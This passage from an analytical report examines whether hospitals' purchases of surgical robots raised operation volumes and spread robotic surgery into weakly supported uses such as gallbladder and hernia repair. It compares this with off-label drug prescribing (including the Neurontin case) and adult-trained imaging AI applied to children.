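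The new adopters did an average of 33.9 prostatectomies in 2016 and 56.8 in 2023, while hospitals that never adopted went from 34.4 to 39.3. The simple difference-in-differences is 18 operations a year. Funada and colleagues more carefully compared each year's new adopters with hospitals that had not yet adopted, and estimated 17.4 extra operations per hospital a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.7 to 24.1.

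The size of the effect is less certain than that interval suggests. When Funada and colleagues included hospitals with incomplete records, the estimate fell to about 12. A different statistical method gave between 3.7 and 10.7, depending on the number of years since adoption. By 2023, the only hospitals left for comparison were the 22 without a robot, which were smaller and less often in populous prefectures. Every method gave an increase in volume, but it's hard to say whether the true increase is nearer five operations a year or twenty.

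The Japanese data are hospital totals and don't include patients' ages or how advanced their cancers were. Funada and colleagues also had no regional analysis to separate market expansion from business stealing. But they cite earlier Japanese research in which hospitals without a robot performed prostatectomies less often once a nearby hospital had one, so some of the 17.4 operations probably came from business stealing.

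*The institutional impact of robotic surgery adoption* (Ro and Do, 2025) used South Korean national insurance records from 2005 to 2017. Hospitals did about 4.9 more prostate cancer operations a quarter immediately after adopting a robot, and the number then rose by 1.1 more each quarter than it had before. The study had no comparison group, so anything else that made prostate surgery more common in those years could have contributed.

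Ro and Do also counted PSA tests, the blood tests used to screen for prostate cancer. A hospital that tests more men will find more cancers and have more candidates for surgery, so a rise in testing could suggest that hospitals were creating demand for their robots. Ro and Do report an upward trend in testing after adoption, which they think suggests an effort to increase volume, but their figures show a slower decline rather than a rise. Testing, adjusted for patient numbers, had been falling by 4.9 per period before adoption, and the trend then shifted upwards by 3.5.

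### Whether buyers would have grown anyway

Hospitals that buy robots differ from those that don't. In Horn and colleagues' sample, adopters averaged 414 beds, compared with 186 at other hospitals, and 94% were urban, compared with 61%. In Wisconsin, hospitals that later bought robots were already doing far more prostate surgery than the others in 2002.

Difference-in-differences compares each hospital with its own past, so a constant difference in size does not bias the estimates. They would be biased if the buyers were about to grow faster anyway. Researchers usually check for this by looking for a pre-trend, a difference in growth before the purchase. Horn and colleagues found little sign of one. In Japan, new adopters and non-adopters did almost the same number of prostatectomies in 2016. Of the six estimates for years before adoption, only the one for five years before differed significantly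 from zero, and only just.

However, a pre-trend test can only detect growth that has already started. A hospital might decide to build up its prostate cancer service and, in one year, hire two urologists, start an advertising campaign and buy a robot. Its earlier figures would be flat, and the robot's estimated effect would include all the growth that followed. Ro and Do themselves suggest that adopters may already have been planning to increase their volume.

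Horn and colleagues' estimate of the rise in prostatectomies falls from 99% to 54% when they allow each hospital its own trend or compare early adopters only with later ones. They suspect that part of the reduction in the second comparison arises because the smaller sample gives more weight to the first years after adoption, when the effect was weaker. Robots probably raised volume by roughly 50% to 100%, but plans that hospitals made before buying them could explain part of even the lower figure.

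The reasons hospitals and suppliers give for these purchases fit this picture. In interviews for *Barriers and enablers to the effective implementation of robotic assisted surgery*, people described pressure from patients and the example of other hospitals. One person from the industry said of prostate surgery that "every patient went where there was a robot." *Assessment of Out-of-Pocket Costs for Robotic Cancer Surgery in US Adults* also names patient demand as a key reason, and adds that non-profit American hospitals can borrow through tax-exempt debt, which makes a robot cheaper to finance. When a hospital buys a robot to attract patients, the patients it attracts are part of its original plan.

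### Whether the timing fits a sunk-cost effect

These studies compare hospitals that have a robot with hospitals that don't. None compares hospitals that paid different prices for the same robot, so their results combine the effect of having spent $2 million with the effect of owning a machine that patients want. Timing offers a rough way to separate the two, because the sunk-cost effect on use tends to fade after payment.

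At American hospitals, the increase in volume grew over time. Horn and colleagues found that prostate cancer admissions were 19% higher in the year of adoption and 108% higher from the third year after it. When their model let the effect keep changing, admissions grew by about a further 9% with each year that a hospital had its robot. If sunk-cost pressure is greatest just after the purchase, it is unlikely to explain much of an increase that came mostly later. But its effect could be larger than the first-year figure suggests, because hospitals had the robot for only part of that year and their surgeons were still learning to use it.

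Much of the apparent decline in the Japanese results probably comes from averaging different groups of hospitals. The estimated effect was 14.3 extra operations in the year of adoption, peaked at 20.3 two years later and fell to 11.7 by the sixth year, when it was no longer statistically significant. Only hospitals that adopted in 2017 had reached their sixth year by 2023, and their average effect over the whole period was 13.7. Hospitals that adopted between 2020 and 2022 contribute only to the estimates for the early years, and their average effects were larger, at 23 to 28.

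Surgeons' learning also complicates the timing test. In the study of eight Japanese institutions, surgeons at the less busy hospitals became significantly faster after the first 100 cases. A hospital doing 57 robotic prostatectomies a year, the 2023 average for new adopters in Japan, would take almost two years to reach 100 cases, which is about when the estimated effect peaked. Faster operations let a hospital treat more patients in a day, so the total effect could keep rising even if sunk-cost pressure was strongest early on and then faded.

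Pressure that comes from a hospital's accounts may not fade. If a hospital spreads a $2 million purchase over eight years, its accounts show a charge of $250,000 every year, and a manager who has to cover that charge is under as much pressure in year six as in year one. Intuitive encourages this thinking in *increasing ROI with daVinci robotic surgery*, a web page that advises hospital customers on how to "better amortize your capital cost per case", including by using the robot more. But an extra case recovers part of the purchase price only if the hospital is paid more for it than it costs to perform.

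For many prostatectomies, the payment probably exceeded the marginal cost. Horn and colleagues note that Medicare tends to pay hospitals the average cost of a procedure rather than its marginal cost, so each payment helps cover equipment the hospital already owns. A hospital that ignored its past spending would still want more patients. This profit motive explains the growth at least as well as sunk costs do, and it gives no reason to expect the growth to fade.

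Official volume thresholds give hospitals another reason to seek patients. *Association of surgeon and hospital volume with short-term outcomes* reports that guidelines from NICE, which advises the health service in England, call for at least 150 robotic prostatectomies a year per hospital to ensure cost-effectiveness. In Germany, a clinic needs at least 50 prostatectomies for certification as a prostate cancer center. The English threshold is a sensible guide to where to put a robot before the money is spent, but a hospital that already owns one and does 90 cases a year has a reason to seek 60 more patients to meet it.

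### Bought and leased robots

A better test would compare hospitals that have the same robot on different financial terms. There should be plenty of them. Intuitive (2026) reported that it placed 468 da Vinci systems in the second quarter of 2026, including 254 on operating leases, 131 of which were usage-based. A year earlier, 193 of 395 systems were placed on operating leases. No published study appears to have compared how much hospitals use bought, leased and donated robots.

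The most informative comparison would probably be between hospitals that bought robots and hospitals that leased them at a fixed rent. Under a fixed rent, the next operation costs the hospital about the same as on a robot it owned, and the main difference is that the hospital has not paid $2 million at the start. A usage-based lease would confound the comparison because it also raises the marginal cost. If sunk-cost pressure is strong at first and then fades, buyers should do more operations than renters in the first year or two and about the same number later.

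Selection would still be a problem. Hospitals that are short of cash or unsure of demand are more likely to lease. They may also return underused robots when their leases end, which would leave only the busy ones in the data. Researchers could reduce the first problem by comparing hospitals that had similar prostatectomy volumes and finances before they got a robot, and the second by continuing to count hospitals that returned theirs.

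Hospitals with donated robots would allow an even clearer comparison, because they have no purchase price to recover but still have a machine that attracts patients. If they gained as many prostatectomies as similar hospitals that paid full price, sunk cost would probably not be the cause of the increase.

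## The spread of surgical robots to gallbladder, hernia and cancer operations

Hospitals that bought a robot for prostate surgery could also use it to repair hernias, remove gallbladders and treat other cancers. Surgeons already had a safe keyhole method for many of these operations, and there was little evidence that a robot would improve on it. The spread of surgical robots is probably the best-measured example of an expensive system moving into uses with weak evidence behind them.

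*Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures* (Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick, 2020) covers 169,404 general surgery patients in 73 Michigan hospitals from January 2012 to June 2018. Trained nurses recorded the surgical method from the surgeon's report of each operation, which is more accurate than billing codes. The share of surgeons who used a robot rose from 8.7% to 35.1%, and the share of operations done with a robot rose about eightfold.

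| Operation | Robotic share, 2012 | Robotic share, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All general surgery | 1.8% | 15.1% |
| Inguinal (groin) hernia repair | 0.7% | 28.8% |
| Ventral (abdominal wall) hernia repair | 0.5% | 22.4% |
| Removal of the rectum | 3.1% | 26.7% |
| Reflux surgery | 5.4% | 26.0% |
| Removal of the colon | 2.5% | 16.3% |
| Gallbladder removal | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Complex cancer operations | 2.1% | 3.9% |

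Sheetz and colleagues see little theoretical reason to use a robot for inguinal hernia repair, yet the robot's share of operations grew most there. It grew least in complex cancer operations, where one might expect the extra dexterity to help most. Hernia repair is common and low-risk, so it suits a hospital that wants to fill a robot's schedule, but also a surgeon who wants to practise. The robot's share also rose sharply in rectal and reflux surgery, where surgeons work in tight spaces and its instruments could plausibly help.

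### What the robots replaced

Of the 73 hospitals, 32 were already doing robotic general surgery in 2012 and another 23 started during the study. In those 23, the robotic share of operations rose from 3.1% in the first year to 13.1% in the fourth. The laparoscopic share had been rising by 1.3 percentage points a year before they started, but fell by 0.3 points a year afterwards. The open surgery share kept falling, but by 0.4 points a year instead of 1.6. Robotic surgery therefore seems to have replaced many laparoscopic operations, which cost less and which most general surgeons can already do.

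Sheetz and colleagues describe this trend as consistent across procedures, but their figures for inguinal hernia repairs look different. In the 23 hospitals, open surgery's share of these repairs fell from 74.0% to 60.4% while laparoscopy's rose from 12.8% to 17.5%. Here the robot mostly replaced open surgery, and a patient who avoids an open operation may benefit even if laparoscopy would have worked just as well.

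The study had no comparison group of hospitals that never started, so laparoscopy might have levelled off anyway. Sheetz and colleagues also counted time from each hospital's first robotic general surgery operation, not from the purchase, and a hospital could have owned its robot for years and used it only for prostate surgery. The steady four-year rise therefore doesn't show whether pressure to use the robot was strongest soon after the hospital paid for it.

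Robots can also take a larger share of operations without hospitals treating more people. *Does adoption of new technology increase surgical volume?* (Barry, Janjua and colleagues, 2021) examined 258,785 inguinal hernia repairs at 398 Florida facilities between 2010 and 2018. In a difference-in-differences comparison, the 94 facilities with robots did 9.5% more repairs after adopting them. The study also compared selected early adopters with nearby competitors and estimated increases of 20% to 151%, but those hospitals may not be typical.

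The Florida comparison is rough, because nearly all the facilities with robots were hospitals, while 65% of those without were outpatient surgery centres or other kinds of facility. Still, 9.5% is far below the 50% to 100% increase in prostatectomies that robots probably caused. For hernias, hospitals mainly changed how they operated rather than how many patients they operated on.

### Gallbladders and bile duct injuries

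The best evidence on harm comes from gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy, which surgeons already do mostly by laparoscopy. The main danger is injury to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. This injury is rare but can require further major surgery and shorten the patient's life.

*Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) covered 1,026,088 Medicare patients who had robotic or laparoscopic gallbladder removal between 2010 and 2019. Over that decade, the robot's share of all gallbladder removals rose from 0.1% to 5.2%. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, diagnosis and similar factors, 0.7% of robotic patients had a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair within a year, compared with 0.2% of laparoscopic patients, or about one extra injury for every 200 robotic operations. Overall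 complication rates within 30 days were almost identical.

Surgeons might have picked the robot for patients whose gallbladders were harder to remove, and billing records don't show how badly inflamed a gallbladder was. Kalata and colleagues tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects which treatment patients receive but doesn't otherwise affect how they fare. They used the share of gallbladder removals done robotically in the patient's region the year before. A patient who lives where robots are common is more likely to have robotic surgery than a similar patient elsewhere, for a reason unrelated to her gallbladder.

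The estimated injury rate with this method was 0.4% with a robot and 0.2% with laparoscopy, or about one extra injury in 500 operations. The relative risk was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.14 to 2.63. The smaller gap suggests that patient selection accounts for part of the original difference. However, the estimate would be misleading if the regions that adopted robots fastest had more injuries for another reason, such as less experienced surgeons.

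Surgeons had scheduled 33.7% of the robotic operations in advance, compared with 14.7% of the laparoscopic ones, and fewer of the robotic patients had an inflamed gallbladder. This suggests that surgeons weren't saving the robot for emergencies. Kalata and colleagues think it plausible that robots replaced laparoscopy in at least some of these patients. They cite research on colon surgery in which robots replaced two laparoscopic operations for every open one.

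*Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) tested the patient-selection explanation in another way. It used Medicare records up to 2021 to score each patient's risk of complications, then compared the two methods within the low-, medium- and high-risk thirds. Bile duct injury rates were 0.47% with a robot and 0.15% with laparoscopy in the low-risk third, and 1.03% and 0.33% in the high-risk third. Low-risk patients who had robotic surgery had a higher injury rate than high-risk patients who had laparoscopy.

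This evidence is weaker than it looks. The relative risks in the three groups were 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11, and the margin of error for each group, a third of the total, was about as narrow as for all three combined. A statistical model that assumes the same relative effect for everyone produces such close agreement, so the groups may not be three separate confirmations. The score also predicted complications in general and did not measure how difficult the gallbladder was to remove.

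Inexperience probably caused many of the extra injuries. In *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024) found that 87% of the 4,443 surgeons they identified in Medicare records from 2010 to 2019 had done fewer than ten robotic gallbladder removals. They estimated that a surgeon would need to do 300 to 450 to match the injury rate of laparoscopy. At 50 a year, that would take six to nine years. The estimate is uncertain because so few surgeons had done hundreds of these operations, but Kalata and colleagues found a similar pattern among hospitals. The robotic injury rate was 1.1% in the quarter of hospitals that did the fewest and 0.6% in the quarter that did the most.

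Robotic gallbladder surgery kept growing. FeedBagel's *Robotic Gallbladder Surgery Carries Double the Risk of Bile Duct Injury* summarizes a 2026 study in *JAMA Surgery* of 379,970 Medicare patients. The share of operations done with the robot rose from 9.2% in 2020 to 22.4% in 2023, and robotic patients had more than twice the risk of a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair. Kalata and colleagues published their findings of harm only in September 2023, when surgeons had already moved about a fifth of these operations to the robot, so the growth doesn't mean that hospitals ignored the evidence.

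### Studies that found no extra injuries

Other researchers have found no extra risk of bile-duct injury. A 2025 study in *JAMA Surgery* used insurance claims for adults with acute gallbladder disease to match 35,037 robotic patients with as many similar laparoscopic patients. Injury rates were 0.37% for robotic surgery and 0.39% for laparoscopic surgery, according to *Management of Iatrogenic Bile-Duct Injury After Cholecystectomy, 1995–2025*, and the confidence interval excluded anything close to a doubling. But OR Manager's *Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy raises complication risk in acute care despite similar injury rates* (2025) reports major complications in 8.37% of robotic patients and 5.50% of laparoscopic patients, and a median hospital stay one day longer for the robotic group.

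The findings may conflict partly because researchers count injuries differently. The laparoscopic injury rate in the acute cases was almost twice the Medicare rate, so the acute-case study may have included minor injuries that Kalata and colleagues left out.

The best evidence in the robot's favour comes from a study of 23,513 Mayo Clinic patients by Kandil and colleagues, which adjusted for the severity of disease, each surgeon's caseload and the learning curve. The American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026) reports bile duct injuries in 0.65% of robotic patients and 1.02% of laparoscopic patients. Among patients with acute inflammation, the adjusted odds of injury were 71% lower with the robot. The robotic group had only 23 injuries in all, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A review, *Robotic Cholecystectomy*,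 reports major injury rates of 0.0% to 0.1% when experienced surgeons operate.

These findings and the Medicare findings could all be roughly right. The Mayo researchers compared the two methods after adjusting for surgeons' experience, while the Medicare researchers measured what happened as thousands of surgeons, most of them new to the robot, began using it. A hospital deciding whether to use its robot for gallbladder operations needs to know how beginners perform with it, because it will probably have some. The same problem arises when a hospital relies on an AI system's results from a specialist centre without validating the system locally.

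A benefit in difficult cases would not justify using the robot in every case. epocrates' *Robotic surgery may pay off in complex gallbladder cases* (2026) draws on a study of 863 patients at a referral centre and advises doctors to consider reserving the robot for complex disease. In contrast, surgeons at a veterans' hospital described in *The robotic era* were using it for every gallbladder removal by the end of 2021, whatever the patient's condition. They reported no bile duct injuries, but even at the higher Medicare rate, a hospital would expect only about one such injury in 140 robotic operations.

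### Authorised uses and well-supported uses

Some of the robot's new uses lacked both good evidence and authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In February 2019 the FDA (2019) warned that it had not authorised any surgical robot for mastectomy or to prevent or treat cancer, although surgeons were already using robots for these purposes. It mentioned a small number of reports of injured patients and a limited report of lower long-term survival after robotic surgery for cervical cancer.

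The FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) explained that the agency had cleared robots for hysterectomy, prostatectomy and removal of the colon, operations that cancer patients often have, on the basis of only 30 days of follow-up. Even for these authorised operations, such as removing a cancerous prostate, the FDA had not assessed whether the cancer came back or how long patients lived. It had not authorised robots for mastectomy at all.

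FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* (2021) objected that a robot is a surgical tool, and that the FDA shouldn't expect it to provide a specific therapeutic benefit when it doesn't expect one from a manual instrument. The objection is reasonable if the choice of tool doesn't affect the result of the operation, but a trial by Ramirez and colleagues (2018) had shown that surgeons can't assume this in cancer surgery.

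Ramirez and colleagues randomly assigned 631 women with early cervical cancer at 33 centres to open or minimally invasive radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb and nearby tissue. NEJM Journal Watch reported that 96.5% of the open group and 86.0% of the minimally invasive group were alive without cancer after 4.5 years. In the final analysis, overall survival was 96.2% after open surgery and 90.6% after minimally invasive surgery, according to Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques*.

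The trial is better evidence about keyhole surgery than about robots. The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial of Minimally Invasive vs Open Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy* reports that only 15.6% of the minimally invasive group, about 50 women, had robotic surgery. Results were similar for the robotic and laparoscopic patients, but with so few robotic patients, the trial could have missed a real difference.

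Before a randomised trial found worse survival with minimally invasive surgery, surgeons used it for nearly 75% of radical hysterectomies for cervical cancer. Houston Methodist notes that earlier studies had found it as effective as open surgery for endometrial cancer, which begins in the lining of the womb. Surgeons seem to have assumed that the same was true for cervical cancer. By 2022, the minimally invasive share had fallen to about 11%. Money already spent on robots evidently didn't stop surgeons from abandoning this use, but radical hysterectomy is uncommon, so hospitals lost little robot time.

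Two newer trials compare robotic and open surgery for cervical cancer. *ROCC/GOG-3043* (Leitao and Walker, 2025) describes one that will measure disease-free survival after three years in a planned 840 patients. Its results are expected around 2030. The Karolinska Institute in Sweden is running the other, with a planned 800 patients, according to FindATrial's *Comparing robot-assisted and open surgery for early stage cervical cancer*.

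On 15 December 2025, the FDA cleared Intuitive's single-port robot, which works through one incision, for mastectomies that preserve the nipple. Long-term evidence was not yet available. The clearance document, which the firm Innolitics reproduces, describes a change to the label but no technical change to the machine. The supporting evidence was a test on a cadaver and a randomised trial with 53 patients. One of the 26 patients who had robotic surgery had a serious complication, compared with six of the 27 who had open surgery, but the difference could be due to chance. The mastectomy itself took an average of 128 minutes per breast with the robot and 85 without. The document gives no figures for recurrence or long-term survival.

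The clearance also reduced the evidence that researchers will collect. The American Society of Breast Surgeons (2026) reports that a randomised trial of the same robot stopped enrolling patients before reaching its target because the FDA had cleared the device, though the researchers will follow existing participants for five years. Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon (2026), in a *Citizen Petition* for a patient-safety group, asked the FDA to withdraw the clearance until long-term results are available. They also wrote that the agency had removed its 2019 and 2021 warnings from its website in 2024 without explanation. By February 2026, seven weeks after the clearance, the Mayo Clinic (2026) was advertising the operation.

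| Use of a surgical robot | FDA authorisation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mastectomy before December 2025 | None | Little |
| Nipple-sparing mastectomy with the single-port robot since then | Yes | Short-term results from 53 patients |
| Hysterectomy for cervical cancer | For the operation, on 30-day results | Worse survival after minimally invasive surgery, mostly laparoscopic |
| Gallbladder removal | Yes | Conflicting on injuries, with no clear benefit in routine cases |
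| Inguinal hernia repair | Yes | No clear advantage over laparoscopy in a randomised trial |

Most of the growth in Michigan was in operations like the last two. The standard da Vinci has clearance for general laparoscopic surgery, so a hospital that checked only for authorisation would have approved nearly all of that growth. Sheetz and colleagues point out that surgeons are largely free to use a robot for any procedure they choose.

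### Whether hospitals were filling idle robots

The only direct testimony about idle robots seems to come from a 2014 article in the trade magazine Managed Care. Rachel Klein, a consultant at the Advisory Board, which advises hospitals on business planning, said a hospital that bought its robot for prostatectomy "now has extra time available when the robot is sitting there." She said the hospital asks its doctors who else would be interested, and in many cases the gynaecologists volunteer.

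In the same article, Klein put the average hospital's robotic prostatectomies at 50 to 75 a year. Rajesh Laungani, a urological surgeon, had calculated that a robot at his former hospital in Atlanta would break even at about 270 cases a year. If that was typical, the average hospital needed around 200 other operations a year to cover the cost of its robot. Intuitive's figures show that robotic prostatectomies fell by 20% while robotic hysterectomies rose by 36%.

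Klein was describing gynaecology, though, and spoke before most of the growth in robotic general surgery. Filling a robot's idle time can also make financial sense, as it probably did for many prostatectomies.

That defence is weak for gallbladder removal. Mullens and colleagues note that hospitals receive the same payment for a robotic operation as for a laparoscopic one. Kalata and colleagues cite one hospital where a robotic removal cost $8,870 and a laparoscopic one $5,771. Part of that gap may be a share of the robot's purchase price, but robotic instruments alone usually cost more than laparoscopic ones. So a hospital that moves a patient from laparoscopy to the robot probably loses money on that operation. Managers might still encourage the move if they judged the robot by its average cost per case.

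Surgeons have their own reasons to prefer the robot. It is more comfortable to operate, its extra arm helps in hospitals short of skilled assistants, and many younger surgeons trained on one. Surgeons did not pay for the machine, so any sunk-cost pressure would have to reach them through managers, for example through how a hospital allocates operating time. None of the studies recorded what managers asked surgeons to do.

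There is more evidence that competition and marketing contributed to the spread. Sheetz and colleagues cite research in which patients in highly competitive areas were two to five times as likely to have robotic surgery as those in areas with little competition. Hospitals start advertising their robots as soon as they get them. According to *Managed Care*, a team led by surgeon Marty Makary reported in 2011 that 89% of the hospital websites it examined called robotic surgery clinically superior and that none mentioned risks.

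Competition, marketing and surgeons' preferences probably explain most of the spread, and idle robot time probably added to it at hospitals that had few prostate patients. Researchers could test whether idle time matters by comparing hospitals that own the same robot and face similar competition. If it does, those with the fewest prostatectomies should have expanded fastest into hernia and gallbladder operations.

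Buying a robot may lead a hospital to use it for new operations even if no one is trying to recover the money, because its surgeons need to learn to operate it. Sheetz and colleagues note in their learning-curve study that surgeons use gallbladder removal to build robotic skills and meet local credentialing standards because they already know the operation well. Patients who could have had routine laparoscopy bear the risk while their surgeons learn.

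## Off-label use of drugs and of medical AI

Most of the surgical robot's growth was in operations that the FDA had authorised, and the hospitals that performed them had usually paid for the machine. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes an epilepsy drug off-label for bipolar disorder is using it for something the FDA hasn't approved, and has usually invested nothing in it. Off-label prescribing therefore gives some idea of how far untested uses spread when the user has no money to recover.

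### Different rules for doctors and makers

In the United States, the FDA decides which drugs and devices companies may sell and for what purposes, but the states regulate the practice of medicine. Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, explains that a doctor may therefore use an authorised device for another purpose without seeking further FDA authorisation, as long as she is practising medicine and has not altered the device. She must still have sound scientific reasons, and an injured patient can sue her for malpractice. As of 2021, no appellate court had ruled that doctors must tell patients when a use is off-label.

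Manufacturers have much less freedom than doctors. The federal statute doesn't expressly ban off-label promotion, but the FDA treats it as evidence of misbranding, which is a crime. Companies may still give hospitals and insurers truthful information that goes beyond the label. The difference makes sense because a doctor is responsible for a patient she has examined, whereas a company profits from every sale and would have little reason to pay for trials if it could advertise a new use without them.

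A maker may also have to warn the hospital that buys its device. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a surgeon had used a da Vinci robot to perform a prostatectomy on an obese patient, although the user manual warned against the procedure in such patients. The Washington Supreme Court held that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Davis regards the operation as off-label use, though the court did not call it that. Under the ruling, the warning must go to the organization that paid for the robot and has the most reason to keep using it.

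British guidance on devices is more cautious. Under *Off-label use of a medical device*, which the UK government updated in July 2023, clinicians who depart from the maker's instructions without the maker's approval do so at their own risk, and injured patients can sue them or their employer. If no suitable device is available, which the guidance describes as rare, the clinician should write a risk assessment and take precautions, and must tell the patient. Laboratories that run a diagnostic test on a type of sample the maker hasn't recommended are responsible for the test and should have strong data to support it. A hospital that gives an AI system a new kind of scan is in much the same position.

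### When off-label use is good medicine

When a drug isn't approved for a use, the reason is often economics rather than poor results. The FDA requires slow, expensive studies, so companies have little incentive to seek approval for additional uses, according to Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006). A doctor may reasonably prescribe off-label when the approved drugs have failed or would interact with something else the patient takes, or when the illness is severe enough to justify more risk.

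Some patients have no alternative to off-label drugs. *Off-Label Medication* notes that researchers are unlikely to run randomised trials in certain populations. These include children and people with rare diseases, who may be too few to fill a trial. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* describes off-label use as often necessary and not necessarily wrong, provided that the doctor weighs the alternatives and obtains consent. Several paediatric guidelines recommend off-label drugs without mentioning that they are off-label.

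### How much off-label prescribing has good evidence behind it

Most off-label prescribing lacks strong evidence. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a 2001 survey in which American doctors recorded their prescriptions and the condition each one was for. The study covered 160 common drugs, which doctors prescribed about 725 million times that year. About 150 million of those prescriptions, or 21%, were off-label, and 73% of the off-label ones had little or no scientific support. So roughly 15% of all prescriptions for these drugs were for poorly supported off-label uses.

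Radley and his co-authors counted a use as supported if a standard reference work listed at least good evidence that the drug was effective for it. Some of the other uses may have worked without anyone having shown it.

Doctors in Quebec have to record why they prescribe each new drug and why they stop it, so their records can be used to study harm. Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. About 12% of the prescriptions (17,847) were off-label, according to The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown*. Patients had 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 months of on-label treatment and 21.7 per 10,000 months of off-label treatment without strong evidence, or about one extra event for every 90 years of such treatment. After adjustment for differences between patients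 and drugs, the risk was 54% higher than with on-label treatment.

Where strong evidence supported the off-label use, the adjusted risk was 10% higher than for on-label use (95% confidence interval 12% lower to 38% higher), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients who receive drugs off-label may be sicker to begin with, which could explain some of the extra harm. But if that explained all of it, the well-supported uses should have looked riskier too, so the quality of the evidence seems to matter more than whether the use is on-label.

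Later estimates of the off-label share of prescriptions vary widely. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* collects studies from 2021 to 2024 in which the share ranges from 2.57% to 62.36%. *Analysis of off-label drug use and its influencing factors in pediatric patients* reports a share of about 10% for children at one hospital's ear, nose and throat department. The studies cover different departments and patients, so no single figure describes off-label prescribing in general.

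### Neurontin and who had paid for it

Gabapentin was the drug that American doctors most often prescribed off-label in 2001, at 83% of its prescriptions. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, sold it as Neurontin. The FDA had approved Neurontin in December 1993 only as an add-on treatment for epileptic seizures, but the company also promoted it for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine and several other conditions.

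The Department of Justice's *WARNER-LAMBERT TO PAY $430 MILLION* (2004) describes how the company promoted Neurontin for off-label uses. It paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings", some in Hawaii or at the Atlanta Olympics, where speakers presented these uses. It also paid doctors to let sales representatives sit in on appointments and advise on treatment. It promoted the drug for bipolar disorder even though a study had found that a placebo worked as well or better. Sales to the Department of Veterans Affairs rose from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002.

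Warner-Lambert, by then owned by Pfizer, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million, equal to about two months of Neurontin sales. KFF Health News' *Pfizer Formally Pleads Guilty to Fraud in Whistleblower Lawsuit* reports that Pfizer earned $2.7 billion from the drug in the year before the plea, with about 90% of prescriptions off-label.

In this case the maker, Warner-Lambert, bore the sunk cost of developing and launching Neurontin, and every new use brought in revenue. But past spending may not have driven the promotion, since each additional prescription was presumably very profitable in itself. The one motive that the Department of Justice describes in detail also concerns future profit. Warner-Lambert chose not to seek approval for the new uses because approval would have helped cheap generic versions of Neurontin compete with a successor drug the company was planning.

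The doctors had no such investment. Warner-Lambert paid some of them, which gave them a reason to prescribe Neurontin but not a sunk cost. A doctor who switched her patients to another drug would not have wasted any of her own money.

Researchers can therefore learn little from off-label prescribing about how sunk costs affect a buyer's behaviour. It does show that poorly supported uses can become very common without sunk costs, so an untested use of a hospital's AI system is not, on its own, evidence of sunk-cost pressure. Researchers would learn more from doctors who buy equipment for their own clinics. For example, they could compare how often doctors who bought their own laser and doctors who use a hospital's laser use it off-label.

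Medical AI usually falls between these cases. As with surgical robots, the hospital pays for the system and the doctors who use it typically don't.

### A new population or a new task

The FDA's label for an imaging AI system covers a specific clinical task and a specific population, as Whitney and colleagues point out in an ethical analysis of off-label imaging AI. Changing either one makes the use off-label, such as using an adult pneumonia detector on children or to look for broken ribs.

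Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested a real example of the first kind in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*. Lunit INSIGHT CXR is a commercial system trained on 262,445 X-rays of adults, and its European certificate covers patients aged 14 and over. The researchers ran it on 958 X-rays of children aged 2 to 14 at a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. One of the paper's listed affiliations is Lunit, which gave technical support but had no part in the design or analysis.

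The system did well overall. It scores each X-ray from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen abnormal X-ray would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 94% of the time. But Lunit recommends treating any score above 15 as positive, a threshold chosen for adults. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that 44.5 would be better for these children.

| Threshold | Abnormal X-rays missed, out of 200 | Normal X-rays flagged, out of 758 |
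|---|---|---|
| 15, for adults | 25 | 134 |
| 44.5, for children | 40 | About 58 |

The higher threshold more than halves the false alarms but misses 15 more children with an abnormality. Which threshold is better depends on whether a radiologist checks every X-ray anyway. A hospital that simply switched the system on for children would not know it had this choice. The higher threshold may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers chose and tested it on the same X-rays.

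Accuracy was 90% for children aged 7 to 14 but only 78% for those aged 2 to 6. One likely reason is the thymus, an organ that is large in young children and can look like an enlarged heart on an X-ray.

The same study contains an example of a changed task. A four-year-old had a malformation of the blood and lymph vessels in the chest wall, which is not one of the ten findings the system can report. The system marked the right area but labelled the problem as fluid around the lung and consolidation, the dense patches typical of pneumonia. A radiologist would have found the marked area useful but would have been wrong to trust the label.

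*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, some of which used the same patients, and all but two reported that AI performed worse in children than in adults. Systems that look for small lung nodules found 68% to 100% of them in adults but 26% to 68% in children. A system for tuberculosis caught as few as 19% of childhood cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging*.

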